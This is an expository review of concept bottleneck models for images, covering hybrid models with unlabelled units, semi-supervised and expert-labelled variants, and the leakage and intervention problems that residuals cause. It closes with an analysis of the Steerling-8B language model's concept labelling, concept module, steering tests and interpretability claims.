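- Expert labels that correct a machine's: a pretrained image model processes every photograph, and an ornithologist answers a limited number of questions about attributes.

When people label only some images or correct a machine's output, the set of concepts stays the same, and the open question is how well each concept matches what it names in the images. Labelling only some of the concepts also leaves the model with variables that can't be described in words.

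### Unlabelled units beside labelled ones

CBM-AUC, which Sawada and Nakamura (2022) introduced in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, joins a supervised bottleneck to a self-explaining neural network. Its output is a sum over labelled and unlabelled units,

$$f(x) = \sum_j \theta_j(x)\, c_j(x),$$

where $c_j(x)$ is the value of unit $j$ and a second network computes its weight $\theta_j(x)$ for each image. Training minimises

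$$L_Y + \alpha L_{\text{dis}} + \beta L_\theta + \lambda \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{labelled}} L_{C_j}.$$

$L_Y$ and $L_{C_j}$ are the usual losses for the output and the labelled concepts. For $L_{\text{dis}}$, a small network is trained to detect whether a list of concept values and a list of image features come from the same photograph, which it can do only if the concept values contain information about the photograph. $L_\theta$ keeps the weights close to the actual effect of small changes in the units on the output.

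On the birds, Sawada and Nakamura added 144 unlabelled units to the 112 attributes. The share of species predicted wrongly fell from 19.9% to 17.7%, and adding only 16 units lowered it to 18.3%. They also tested driving scenes, with 21 labelled concepts such as "traffic light is green" and 9 unlabelled units. The average F1 score for predicting four driving actions rose from 0.61 to 0.66, and the score for the labelled concepts rose from 0.29 to 0.34.

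The gain on the birds probably comes from the extra units making up for attributes that the model predicts wrongly. Missing concepts can hardly explain it, because the voted labels already identify nearly every species.

In another experiment, Sawada and Nakamura kept the total at 112 units but replaced randomly chosen labelled units with unlabelled ones. Species accuracy changed only slightly, whereas an ordinary bottleneck that lost the same attributes became much less accurate. But the correlation between the units and the human attributes fell about as fast as in the ordinary bottleneck, so the unlabelled units preserved accuracy without rediscovering the missing attributes. In the driving model, the influential pixels for one unlabelled unit covered a traffic sign, the signals and the cars ahead, a mixture that Sawada and Nakamura call entangled.

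Sinha and Zhang discuss CBM-AUC among the remedies for leakage, on the theory that concepts leak because the bottleneck is too narrow. But in their own comparison of designs, they do not credit it with preventing leakage, and Mahinpei and colleagues had found that a spare variable did not reliably remove leaked information from the named ones.

### Unlabelled factors that never reach the output

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, also give the model unlabelled variables but keep them away from the prediction. A GlanceNet is based on a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes an image as a short list of uncertain numbers $z$ and reconstructs the image from them. Some of these numbers, $z_J$, are the concepts. The others are "opaque" factors, which help to reconstruct the image but which the classifier never receives. Training maximises

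$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x \mid z) + \log p(y \mid z_J)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid y)\big) - \gamma\, \Omega(z_J, g).$$

The first two terms reward accurate reconstruction of the image $x$ and prediction of the class $y$. The KL term measures how far the encoded numbers are from a typical distribution for the class, and penalising it encourages the numbers to vary separately. $\Omega$ penalises differences between the concepts and the available human labels $g$.

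The aim is alignment, which means that each concept value depends on one real factor and rises or falls steadily with it. Marconato and colleagues tested this on two sets of artificial images and on celebrity faces, with concept labels for 1% to 100% of the training images. GlanceNets were better aligned than ordinary bottlenecks in 13 of 15 comparisons and about as accurate in 14. With labels for 1% of the images, both models aligned well on the artificial images but poorly on the faces. The models had about as many variables as there were labelled factors, so these tests provide little evidence of how well opaque factors capture everything else in a picture.

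GlanceNets also reject images that are unlike the training data. They reject an image if its code lies far from the typical codes of every class or if its reconstruction is poor, with thresholds that accept about 95% of the training images. Marconato and colleagues repeated the experiment in which a model learns only "is a 4" and "is a 5" and is then used to classify other digits as odd or even. They measured leakage as twice the distance between the accuracy and 50%, so an accuracy of 64% means 28% leakage. Leakage was about 28% for an ordinary bottleneck and about 2% for a GlanceNet. Without the rejection step, the GlanceNet's leakage rose to about 30%.

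The low figure therefore comes from rejection, not from better concepts. The GlanceNet recognised about 85% of the test digits as unfamiliar, and the test counted a random guess for each. Rejecting unfamiliar digits is sensible, but it doesn't help with leakage on familiar images. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), the same three researchers criticised their design on other grounds. They argued that interpretability requires alignment with the user's own vocabulary, and that GlanceNets still need a "moderate but non-trivial" number of labels.

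CBM-AUC's free units raise accuracy, but part of the prediction then depends on units without names. By contrast, a GlanceNet's output depends only on its concepts, so its opaque factors can't make up for a concept list that is too short.

### Labels for some of the images

A semi-supervised bottleneck is trained on images that all have class labels, but only a few have concept labels. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called SSCBM that makes two guesses for each missing concept label. One is an average of the labels of the most similar labelled images, with more weight on closer images. If the three nearest images are at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the first two show a hooked beak and the third doesn't, the guess for "hooked beak" is 0.75.

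The other guess comes from a heat map of how well each position in the image matches the model's representation of the concept. The system averages the map and predicts that the concept is present if the average exceeds a threshold. An extra loss penalises disagreement between the two guesses, so that the concept has to match something in the image.

Accuracy depends on the number of labelled images as follows. The skin images are the Derm7pt set with its seven checklist criteria, and the last two rows are models trained on all the concept labels:

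| Concept labels | Bird concepts | Species | Skin concepts | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image per class | 89.0% | 66.7% | 66.6% | 66.8% |
| 10% of images | 90.9% | 67.7% | 73.7% | 70.1% |
| 20% of images | 92.1% | 70.1% | 76.5% | 74.6% |
| All, ordinary bottleneck | 94.0% | 67.3% | 74.3% | 75.4% |
| All, concept embedding model | 96.4% | 79.8% | 77.2% | 75.9% |

The concept embedding model is the fairer comparison because SSCBM uses the same design. With only 10% of the images labelled, SSCBM scored 12 points lower than that model on species accuracy and 6 points lower on diagnostic accuracy. With 20% of the skin images labelled, the diagnostic difference almost disappeared.

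The bird results are less impressive than they look. If the labels are the usual ones, decided by vote for each species, all photographs of a species share the same concept labels. The system knows the species of every training photograph, so it could copy the labels from one labelled photograph per species to the rest. The skin images are a more realistic test because they are labelled individually.

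Hu and colleagues also tested how much each guess matters. With 10% of the skin images labelled, concept accuracy fell from 73.7% to 70.1% without the guess from similar images, and to 56.1% without the guess from heat maps. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) applies the same two guesses to medical images, with labels for 10% or 40% of them.

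Having a few labels does not always give better accuracy than having none. Label-free CBM correctly identified 74.3% of the birds, more than SSCBM did with any number of labels in the table. On the skin images, its accuracy was only 55.4%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of classes, which gives GPT-3 little to generate concepts from.

### Asking an expert about what the machine doesn't know

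In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) start from the finding that machine labels often mean something other than their names suggest. They suspect that a vision-language model is better at identifying similar images than at matching words to images, so their system, VH-CBM, keeps the model's image features but takes the concept labels from people.

For each concept, a Gaussian process spreads these labels from one image to another. This is a statistical method that estimates a value at a new point from known values nearby, together with an uncertainty that grows as the known points get farther away. The similarity of two images with features $z_a$ and $z_b$ is

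$$K(z_a, z_b) = \alpha^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|z_a - z_b\|^2}{2\rho^2}\right),$$

where the system learns the scales $\alpha$ and $\rho$ from the data. With $\alpha = 1$, images at a distance of $\rho$ have a similarity of 0.61, and at three times that distance it is 0.01. A labelled parrot therefore affects the estimates for similar photographs and hardly any others. A linear layer then learns to predict the class from the estimated concepts, using all the training images.

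The expert first labels every concept in 40 random images. In each of five further rounds, the system draws 95 random images, calculates its uncertainty about each concept in each image, and selects only the most uncertain image-concept pairs for the expert to label. For celebrity faces with 39 attributes, each round has 3,705 pairs, and the expert labels 2,340 of them, as many as in 60 fully labelled images. Drawing a random pool first keeps the system from selecting many near-identical images.

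The total is equivalent to 340 fully labelled images. That is a small share of each collection, but it still means 13,260 answers for the faces and 38,080 for the birds. Debole and colleagues used existing labels in place of a live expert. These are the AUCs of the concept predictions:

| Images | Share labelled | Best machine-labelled model | Ordinary bottleneck, same number of labels | VH-CBM with CLIP | VH-CBM with DINOv3 | Ordinary bottleneck, all labels |
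|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.7% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 1.4% | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Birds | 7.0% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

On three of the four collections, 340 images' worth of human labels gave far better concepts than machine labels for every image. Most of that gain comes from the human labels, because an ordinary bottleneck trained with the same number also beat the machine-labelled models on those collections. VH-CBM improves on the ordinary bottleneck more in F1 score than in AUC. On Shapes3d, the F1 score was 0.77 for the ordinary bottleneck and 0.91 for VH-CBM with CLIP. VH-CBM's probabilities were also much closer to the true frequencies than those of any other bottleneck compared.

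Carefully choosing which images to label made little difference. With CLIP's features, it raised the F1 score for concepts by 1 to 3 points over labelling random images. With features from DINOv3, a network trained on images without text, labelling random images did as well as careful selection or up to 4 points better. A user could therefore skip the selection step and label a few hundred random images.

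Two of the collections are weak tests of explanations. The seven "concepts" for the skin lesions are types of lesion, which already determine whether a lesion is malignant. On the birds, features can again score well on the voted labels just by being good at recognising species. VH-CBM with DINOv3 had an F1 score of 0.88 for the species, compared with 0.69 for the ordinary bottleneck with all labels. The stronger image features probably explain much of this gap. Leakage could also explain some of it, because the final layer receives decimal scores, but Debole and colleagues did not measure leakage.

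### Accurate concepts that the output ignores

The main objection to free units and residuals is that the output may depend on them instead of the named concepts, even if the named concepts are accurate. This can happen in any model with a path to the output that bypasses the named concepts, including the language model Steerling-8B.

Suppose a model computes its parrot score from a named concept and one free unit $u$:

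$$\text{score} = a \times \text{beak} + b \times u.$$

In the training photographs, both values are 1 for parrots and 0 for other birds, and the score should be 3 for parrots and 0 for the rest. Any weights with $a + b = 3$ fit perfectly. Training could end with $a = 3$ and $b = 0$, or with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 2.8$, and concept accuracy would be 100% in both cases.

Suppose a leaf covers part of a parrot's beak, and the model gives both variables a value of 0.1. The score is 0.3 with either pair of weights, below the 1.5 needed to classify the bird as a parrot. A birder sees the hook and corrects "beak" to 1. With the first pair of weights, the score rises to 3.0. With the second pair, it rises only to $0.2 + 0.28 = 0.48$, and the model still doesn't classify the bird as a parrot.

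Training often favours the free unit because the named variable has to match the beak labels, while $u$ can take whatever values best predict the species. If "beak" sometimes predicts the wrong species in the training photographs and $u$ never does, the best fit puts all the weight on $u$.

Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021) present an extreme case in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*. They attach a concept layer to an image classifier and train a second classifier to match the first one's predictions using the concepts. The reported predictions come from the first classifier, which uses image features directly, so correcting a concept afterwards cannot change them. Including concept labels in training slightly raised the share of birds the first classifier identified, from 63.1% to 65.3%.

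Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured both the benefit of a residual and the danger. They cut the bird vocabulary from 112 concepts to 22, and that of a collection of 50 kinds of animals from 85 to 9. Accuracy before any corrections was:

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with yes-or-no values | 47.9% | 68.2% |
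| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| 20 residual units | 64.4% | 91.9% |
| 20 residual units, trained for corrections | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

The residual recovered nearly all the accuracy lost by using the short vocabulary. On the animals, the model with the residual did better than a linear classifier given the nine concepts without error, so the residual must have supplied information that those concepts lack.

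With 20 residual units, correcting the bird concepts still improved the predictions. With 500 units and no special training, accuracy barely changed however many concepts Marcou and colleagues corrected. The concept predictions were about as accurate as before, so a developer who checked only concept accuracy would have missed the problem.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, test the unnamed path directly by replacing its values with ones that do not depend on the image and counting how often the prediction stays the same. If it stays the same for 600 of 1,000 images, the Sidechannel Independence Score is 0.6. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits themselves, from which a sufficiently flexible model could compute the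 sum. A complete set of concepts therefore does not guarantee that the model will use them.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to fit the residual only after the concepts. In the hybrid version of the post-hoc concept bottleneck by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, a simple classifier first learns to predict the class from the concepts alone. A second predictor then learns to add what is missing from the network's original features. In the parrot example, the first step sets $a$ to 3 and leaves nothing for $u$ to add, so corrections work.

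The drawback appears when the concepts are often wrong in training. If a hidden beak has a value of 0.1 and contributes only 0.3, the second predictor can learn from the plumage to add the missing 2.7. When a birder then corrects the beak to 1, the score becomes 5.7, because the second predictor still adds 2.7 for an error that has been corrected. Nothing limits the size of the second predictor's contribution either, so it may determine most of the score when the concept vocabulary is poor. Marcou and colleagues describe a later system, the incremental residual bottleneck, designed to match parts of the residual with further named concepts.

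Debot and Marra instead penalise the model during training for predicting differently with and without its unnamed path. In a linear model that predicts "young" for celebrity faces, this moved most of the weight from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair", while accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. Models also responded better to corrections. A stronger penalty reduces accuracy more when the concepts are insufficient, so the designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

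How much a model needs its free units also depends on the final layer. Suppose a task asks whether exactly one of two concepts is present. A weighted sum of the two concepts can't answer this, but it can if it also includes one free unit for "the first but not the second" and another for the reverse. Such a model needs its free units even though the two concepts determine the answer. On the digit sums, Debot and Marra found that most designs with simple, readable final layers either relied on the unnamed path to be accurate or did without it and were very inaccurate. Designs with a neural network at the end could be accurate without the unnamed path, but it is hard to read how they combine the concepts.

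Other researchers force the residual to be independent of the concepts. In the parrot example, $u$ could then no longer duplicate the beak, so the model would have to use the named variable. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* compares ways of doing this and warns that a model can respond well to corrections while its residual still contains much of the same information as its concepts. A better check is to disturb the residual as well. By this test, a model trained on the knee X-rays with a penalty on the mutual information between concepts and residual hardly relied on its residual, while one trained with IterNorm, which only removes correlations, relied on it more.

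Requiring independence limits what the residual can represent, though. Green plumage tends to occur with hooked beaks, so an independent residual can't represent plumage fully. It also can't represent "the first concept but not the second", and Debot and Marra note that forcing independence substantially reduces accuracy in models that need such combinations. A model can still rely heavily on whatever the residual is allowed to contain.

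Marcou and colleagues allow the dependence and use it. Their model learns how concepts and residual units vary together, so that correcting a concept also shifts the related units. For one concept and one unit, the shift is

$$\Delta u = \frac{\text{covariance of beak and } u}{\text{variance of beak}} \times \Delta\text{beak}.$$

If the ratio is 0.8, correcting the hidden beak from 0.1 to 1 raises $u$ from 0.1 to 0.82. With the weights 0.2 and 2.8, the score becomes about 2.5, and the model recognises the parrot. Training also penalises wrong outputs when all the concepts have their true values. With both the shift in the residual and this penalty, corrections worked about equally well with 20 and 500 residual units, and with 20 units the reduced bird model exceeded 90% accuracy once every concept was correct. The penalty matters more than the shift, because the large model trained without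 it did not respond to corrections even though its residual units shifted. Together they make interventions useful again, but the residual still has no name, and the number of covariances to learn grows with the square of the number of variables.

Concept embedding models have no separate residual. They give each concept two lists of numbers, $c^+$ for "present" and $c^-$ for "absent", and compute both from the image. If $p$ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, the final layer receives the mixture

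$$c = p\, c^+ + (1 - p)\, c^-.$$

Correcting "hooked beak" to "yes" sets $p$ to 1, so the final layer receives all of $c^+$ and none of $c^-$. To make such corrections effective, Marcou and colleagues set a random quarter of the concepts to their true values during training, as is usual. Their model was 17 points more accurate than the yes-or-no bottleneck on the reduced bird vocabulary, and it responded strongly to corrections.

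The drawback is that the named concepts now contain the extra information, so an explanation can't report it separately, as it could with a residual. For a parrot, $c^+$ can encode the plumage, the background or the species itself, which fits the results of the blurring experiment by Saralajew and colleagues.

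## Steerling-8B: a language model with machine-labelled and discovered concepts

Steerling-8B, a language model that Guide Labs released in 2026, combines named and unnamed concepts on a much larger scale than the hybrid models for birds and faces, which had at most a few hundred named concepts. It has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and writes text by filling in blanks in blocks of 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Just before the output layer, which scores every possible token, Steerling splits its internal state into three parts: 33,732 "known" concepts that have labels, 101,196 "discovered" concepts that have none, and a residual. It then adds the three parts and passes the sum to the output layer.

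Madsen and colleagues call the known concepts supervised because Steerling learned them from labels. But AI models chose nearly all of these concepts and decided which texts contain them, so they count as generated concepts under the four annotation strategies. People could hardly have done this work by hand. The training text consists of about 11 billion short passages, and one person would need some 30,000 working years to read them all once at 20 seconds each.

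### Atlas: from documents to labels

Madsen and colleagues produced the labels with a pipeline called Atlas, which has three stages:

1. Tagging: they took 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 to 256 tokens. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, wrote short tags for each chunk's topic, purpose, tone and minor details. For a passage about a video game, the tags included "shiny-mechanics", "how-to" and "technical". This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were different.
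2. Grouping: they converted each different tag into a vector and sorted the vectors into 80,000 clusters. Mistral scored how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and about 17,000 clusters failed. It then wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts.
3. Labelling: they trained a smaller model, the annotator, to predict the concepts in a chunk, using 2.3 million of the tagged chunks. They then ran it on 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

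The other known concepts come from fixed lists of about 80 tones, 38 kinds of reference to demographic groups and 8 categories related to AI alignment.

This vocabulary is far broader than any hand-made list in the earlier cases, but most of its concepts are topics. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, technology and the social sciences for 15% each, and medicine for 8%, which reflects the sampled documents. A user can check whether "gradient clipping" contributed to a sentence, but the list is less useful for finding out how the model reached an answer, for example whether it copied a phrase or worked out a sum.

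Mistral rated how clearly a tag or concept was present in a chunk, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central), as a check on the labels. The average was 3.62 for the original tags, 3.50 for the concepts derived from them and 2.94 for the annotator's predictions on new chunks. Some of what Mistral rated was its own output, but people who rated the tags and concepts of 50 chunks scored them about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did.

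Madsen and colleagues count a rating of 2, which means a weak or tangential connection, as a success. That makes sense when collecting tags, because later stages can remove a poor tag but can't recover a missing concept. However, it is a low standard for the final labels, which determine what a concept variable represents. If the annotator attaches "hooked beak" to any passage that mentions parrots, Steerling will learn a variable named "hooked beak" that represents parrots.

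### Why a missing label does not mean "no"

Atlas records only which concepts a chunk has. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design and states that a label means "present" and a missing label means "unknown". Mistral wrote only a limited number of tags for each chunk and did not check the list of concepts to rule any out. A passage about parrots might mention the hooked beak in one sentence but be tagged only with pets, diet and Brazil.

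Missing labels make the annotator hard to train. If training used only the labels that are present, the annotator could get a perfect score by predicting every concept for every chunk. Madsen and colleagues therefore add a second loss that discourages overconfident predictions for unlabelled concepts without treating them all as absent. Missing labels also distort the usual accuracy measures. If the annotator correctly predicts ten concepts but the chunk has labels for only three of them, its measured precision is 30%.

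When Madsen and colleagues train Steerling itself, however, they treat a missing label as a "no". The labels apply to whole chunks, while Steerling predicts concepts for each token, so they first calculate the probability that concept $c$ occurs at least once among the blanked-out tokens of a chunk:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}).$$

If the values for "hooked beak" at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this probability is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.64$. Steerling's training then uses the same concept loss that Koh and colleagues used for birds. The loss is about 0.45 if the chunk is labelled "hooked beak" and 1.02 if it is not. When the annotator misses a hooked beak, training therefore pushes the concept's values down for that chunk. Occasional random omissions would mostly lower the concept's values overall. If the annotator regularly leaves out physical details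 in passages about pets, Steerling can learn to give "hooked beak" low values in those passages.

The reported concept loss is only 0.002 because nearly all the labels are "no", so it is little evidence of how well Steerling detects concepts. In a test on new chunks, the annotator assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each. With that many labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022.

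### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues also tested the names on people. For 100 concepts from different subject areas, they listed the most typical words. They measured how typical a word was by its lift, which is its frequency in chunks labelled with the concept divided by its overall frequency. If "beak" makes up 1% of the words in those chunks and 0.01% of all words, its lift is 100.

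Nine people who saw only these word lists named each list and rated whether its words formed a recognisable concept. They found one in 55% of 303 responses, were unsure in 27%, and found none in 17%.

Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the word lists, without knowing where the names came from. This part covered only 34 concepts:

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
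| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| Concept with a similar vector | 2.72 |
| Neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

On average, the Atlas names were at least as good as the human ones. Mistral had more information, because it was given 50 to 100 tags from each cluster while the human writers were given only the word lists. But the raters judged the names against the same lists, which should have favoured the human writers. The Atlas names also had a larger advantage when the words formed a clear concept, so Mistral was probably describing a real pattern.

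The study supports the naming method, although it covered 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the list. It didn't test whether the labels fit individual passages. "Hooked beak" could be a good name for a list of words about birds of prey even if half the passages with that label never mention a beak.

### The concept module

For each token, most of Steerling's layers work like those of an ordinary language model and produce a list of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state $h$. A small network then estimates a value $k_i$ between 0 and 1 for every known concept. Each concept also has a learned vector $K_i$, and the known part of the state is the sum of these vectors weighted by their values. The discovered part works in the same way with values $u_j$ and vectors $U_j$:

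$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j.$$

The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains, and the output layer receives the total:

$$\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}, \qquad \bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

The output layer is linear, so the score of a token such as "parrot" is also a sum with one term for each concept and one for the residual. In the later stages of training, Madsen and colleagues let only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones contribute at each token, so an explanation includes at most 160 concepts.

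Four losses train the three parts. The language loss penalises wrong predictions of the missing tokens, and the concept loss compares the known concepts with the labels. A reconstruction loss trains the discovered part to match what is left of $h$ after subtracting the vectors of the labelled concepts. An independence loss penalises correlations between the known and discovered parts to keep them from duplicating each other.

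During much of the training, Madsen and colleagues replace the predicted known concepts with the labels, always at first and later half the time. This is meant to reduce leakage, as independent training does in a bottleneck model for birds. In a smaller test model, the replacement strongly affected whether the concept vectors matched their names. Mistral rated how well the top tokens for each vector fitted the concept's name, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating reached about 3.7 when the labels continued to replace predictions half the time, but stayed near 2.6 when replacement stopped early in training.

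The residual has a less obvious consequence. If we substitute its definition into the total, the concepts cancel:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + (h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}) = h.$$

The output layer therefore receives the same input as it would without the concept module. Suppose "parrot" has a score of 5, with 2 from the known concepts, 2 from the discovered ones and 1 from the residual. If the model fails to detect the hooked beak, the known concepts might supply only 0.5, but the residual then grows to 2.5 and the score stays at 5. In an ordinary bottleneck, the same mistake would change the prediction.

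Ismail and colleagues had described a version without a residual, in which the concepts alone determined the output. Madsen and colleagues compared versions with and without the residual in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Removing the residual lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, from about 36% to 31%, so they kept it. To discourage the model from relying on the residual, they randomly dropped some of it during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later.

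### How much of a prediction the concepts account for

To measure predictive coverage, Madsen and colleagues calculate what each of the three parts adds to a token's score. They ignore the signs and divide the amounts from the known and discovered parts by the total for all three. The table shows this "concept contribution" after the main training run, after a shorter run on selected text, and after training to follow instructions. It also shows Mistral's rating of how well the concept vectors matched their names, and the independence loss, where lower is better:

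| After | Concept contribution | Match with names (1–5) | Independence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | 0.851 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Selected text | 0.876 | 3.77 | 1.55 |
| Instruction training | 0.893 | 3.81 | 2.86 |

The residual thus accounts for about 11% of the total in the final model. The other 89% combines known and discovered concepts, and the known concepts could supply most of it or very little. Because the reconstruction loss trains the discovered part to capture whatever the labels leave out, we would expect a high combined share even if the labelled concepts were of little use.

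Ignoring the signs can also hide a large effect of the residual. If the known part adds 6 to a score, the discovered part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1, the final score is 2. The concept contribution is $11/12$, or about 0.92, although the residual is half the final score.

The ratings suggest that most vectors favour suitable tokens, along with some unrelated ones. Mistral produced both these ratings and most of the names, so human ratings would be stronger evidence. The independence loss rose after instruction training, which means that the known and discovered parts overlap more, making it harder to attribute an output to one or the other.

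### What the discovered concepts are

The discovered concepts have no names when training ends. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how the developers name them by looking at the tokens that each concept's vector favours most. One concept favours British spellings and another the word "you" in six languages. Others respond to typing errors or to text with broken character codes. These are useful additions to a list of topics, and the developers would probably not have thought of some of them.

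Guide Labs also scored the concepts for coherence, with measures calculated from the model's vectors. Known concepts mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.45, and discovered ones between 0.20 and 0.30. A language model rated both groups about equally crisp, mostly at 7 or 8 out of 10, but it saw only their top tokens and assigned names. Like the names in Discover-then-Name, top tokens do not show which passages activate a concept.

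There are also probably not 100,000 separate ideas to name. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues build all the discovered vectors from 256 basic directions, so many different combinations of discovered concepts can add up to almost the same vector. They argue that a concept list fixed before training lets different training runs explain their outputs in the same terms, which sparse autoencoders do not guarantee. This advantage applies only to the known concepts, because each run learns the discovered ones afresh.

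### Steering the text with a concept

If the vector for "hooked beak" really represents hooked beaks, adding it to the hidden state should make Steerling write about them. Madsen and colleagues tested this with 72 random concepts by adding each concept's vector to the hidden state in several layers before the concept module. For comparison, they described the concept in the prompt instead. Mistral rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and for how well it read. The harmonic mean combines the two ratings and is low if either one is low:

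| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Main training, concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Main training, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After selected text, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main training run, steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but the text was much worse. About a third of the concepts never switched on in the concept module, no matter how strongly Madsen and colleagues added the concepts' vectors. They concluded that the model could not respond properly because its training had not included such additions.

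They therefore included four short phases of steering practice in the next run. During each, they added a concept's vector at tokens that express the concept, and training then rewarded the model for switching the concept on and for giving more probability to the concept's typical words. In a smaller comparison, this practice mainly improved the quality of the text, raising the quality rating from 0.99 to 1.14 and the concept rating only from 1.21 to 1.24.

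The steering results show that many concept vectors influence the output roughly as their names suggest, and prompting achieves about the same overall score. These results are weaker evidence about explanations, because steering changes the hidden state in earlier layers and the later layers then process the change. An explanation lists what each concept contributed at the end of the model, in a text that nobody steered. A vector can therefore steer the output effectively when added, even if it contributed almost nothing to the original sentence.

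### Capability and scale

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with six open models of similar size, most of them from 2023 and 2024. Before instruction training, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Llama 2 7B scored 48.2%, Llama 3 8B 60.0% and OLMo 2 7B 67.3%. After instruction training, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of six tests, while Llama 3 8B averaged 55.4%.

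These gaps do not measure how much the concepts lower Steerling's performance, because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation and different training text. Some of Steerling's weaknesses also had other causes. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell during the second half of the main run because the training schedule blanked out too many tokens, and recovered after a change to the schedule.

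A fairer comparison uses smaller models that differ only in whether they have a concept module. Ismail and colleagues trained such pairs in three sizes, and the two models in each pair had almost the same accuracy on five tests throughout training. Madsen and colleagues also found only a small drop in performance, which did not grow with the amount of computation. The module's share of the parameters falls from 89% in the smallest model to about 4% in Steerling. But the largest of these smaller training runs with concepts used about 250 times less computation than Steerling, so the drop in performance at Steerling's size still has to be extrapolated.

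The explanations also seemed to improve with scale. As models grew, the concept loss and the independence loss fell, while the concept contribution and the match with names rose. With the same amount of computation, larger models did better on both losses, and models trained on more text had vectors that matched their names better. Steerling roughly followed these trends. Extrapolation from the small models predicted a concept contribution of 0.915 and a match of 3.87, and before instruction training it reached 0.876 and 3.77.

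Madsen and colleagues conclude that models of this kind become easier to understand as they grow. The improving match with names supports this, but the other evidence is weaker. Ismail and colleagues measured concept detection by AUC, which is not inflated by a large number of "no" labels, and found that it stayed flat as the models grew. A higher concept contribution could also come entirely from the discovered concepts, and then a growing share of each prediction would pass through concepts that nobody had labelled.

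### The finding of 500 concepts

Barbiero and colleagues tested Steerling independently of the company. They start from the requirement that if a small change to the input leaves every concept value unchanged, the output should not change either. If the output does change, something besides the concepts is affecting it.

To test this, they calculate the directions in which small changes affect the output and those in which small changes affect the concepts. They then measure how much of the first set lies within the second:

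$$\text{violation} = 1 - \frac{\|Q_c^\top Q_f\|^2}{r}.$$

The columns of $Q_f$ are $r$ perpendicular directions that affect the output, and the columns of $Q_c$ are perpendicular directions that affect the concepts. Suppose the output responds to changes in beak and plumage, but the only concept is "hooked beak". The concept covers one of the two output directions, so the violation is $1 - 1/2 = 0.5$. A violation of 0 means the concepts cover everything that affects the output.

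Barbiero and colleagues ranked Steerling's known concepts by how active they were and included more and more of them. The violation fell below 0.1 with about 500 concepts, or 1.5% of the list, and they conclude that predictions depend almost exclusively on these concepts. In a similar test of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model that wrote out its reasoning before answering, the violation was above 0.8, so the written reasoning was a poor guide to what determined the answer.

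The Steerling test left out the discovered concepts, and probably the residual too, so its result does not establish that named concepts have very high predictive coverage. In a second experiment, Barbiero and colleagues switched off all but the 16 most active known concepts, and those 16 then covered the output completely. This would be impossible with the residual in place, because $\bar{h}$ would equal $h$ whatever the concepts were. The first result therefore seems to mean that about 500 concepts account for nearly all of the known part, but it leaves open how much of the whole prediction that part supplies.

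The other 33,000 known concepts may still be useful, because the ranking depends on which concepts are active. A passage about contract law should involve a different 500 from one about parrots. The figure of 500 is hard to reconcile with the limit of 32 known concepts per token, unless the test covered several tokens or ran without that limit.

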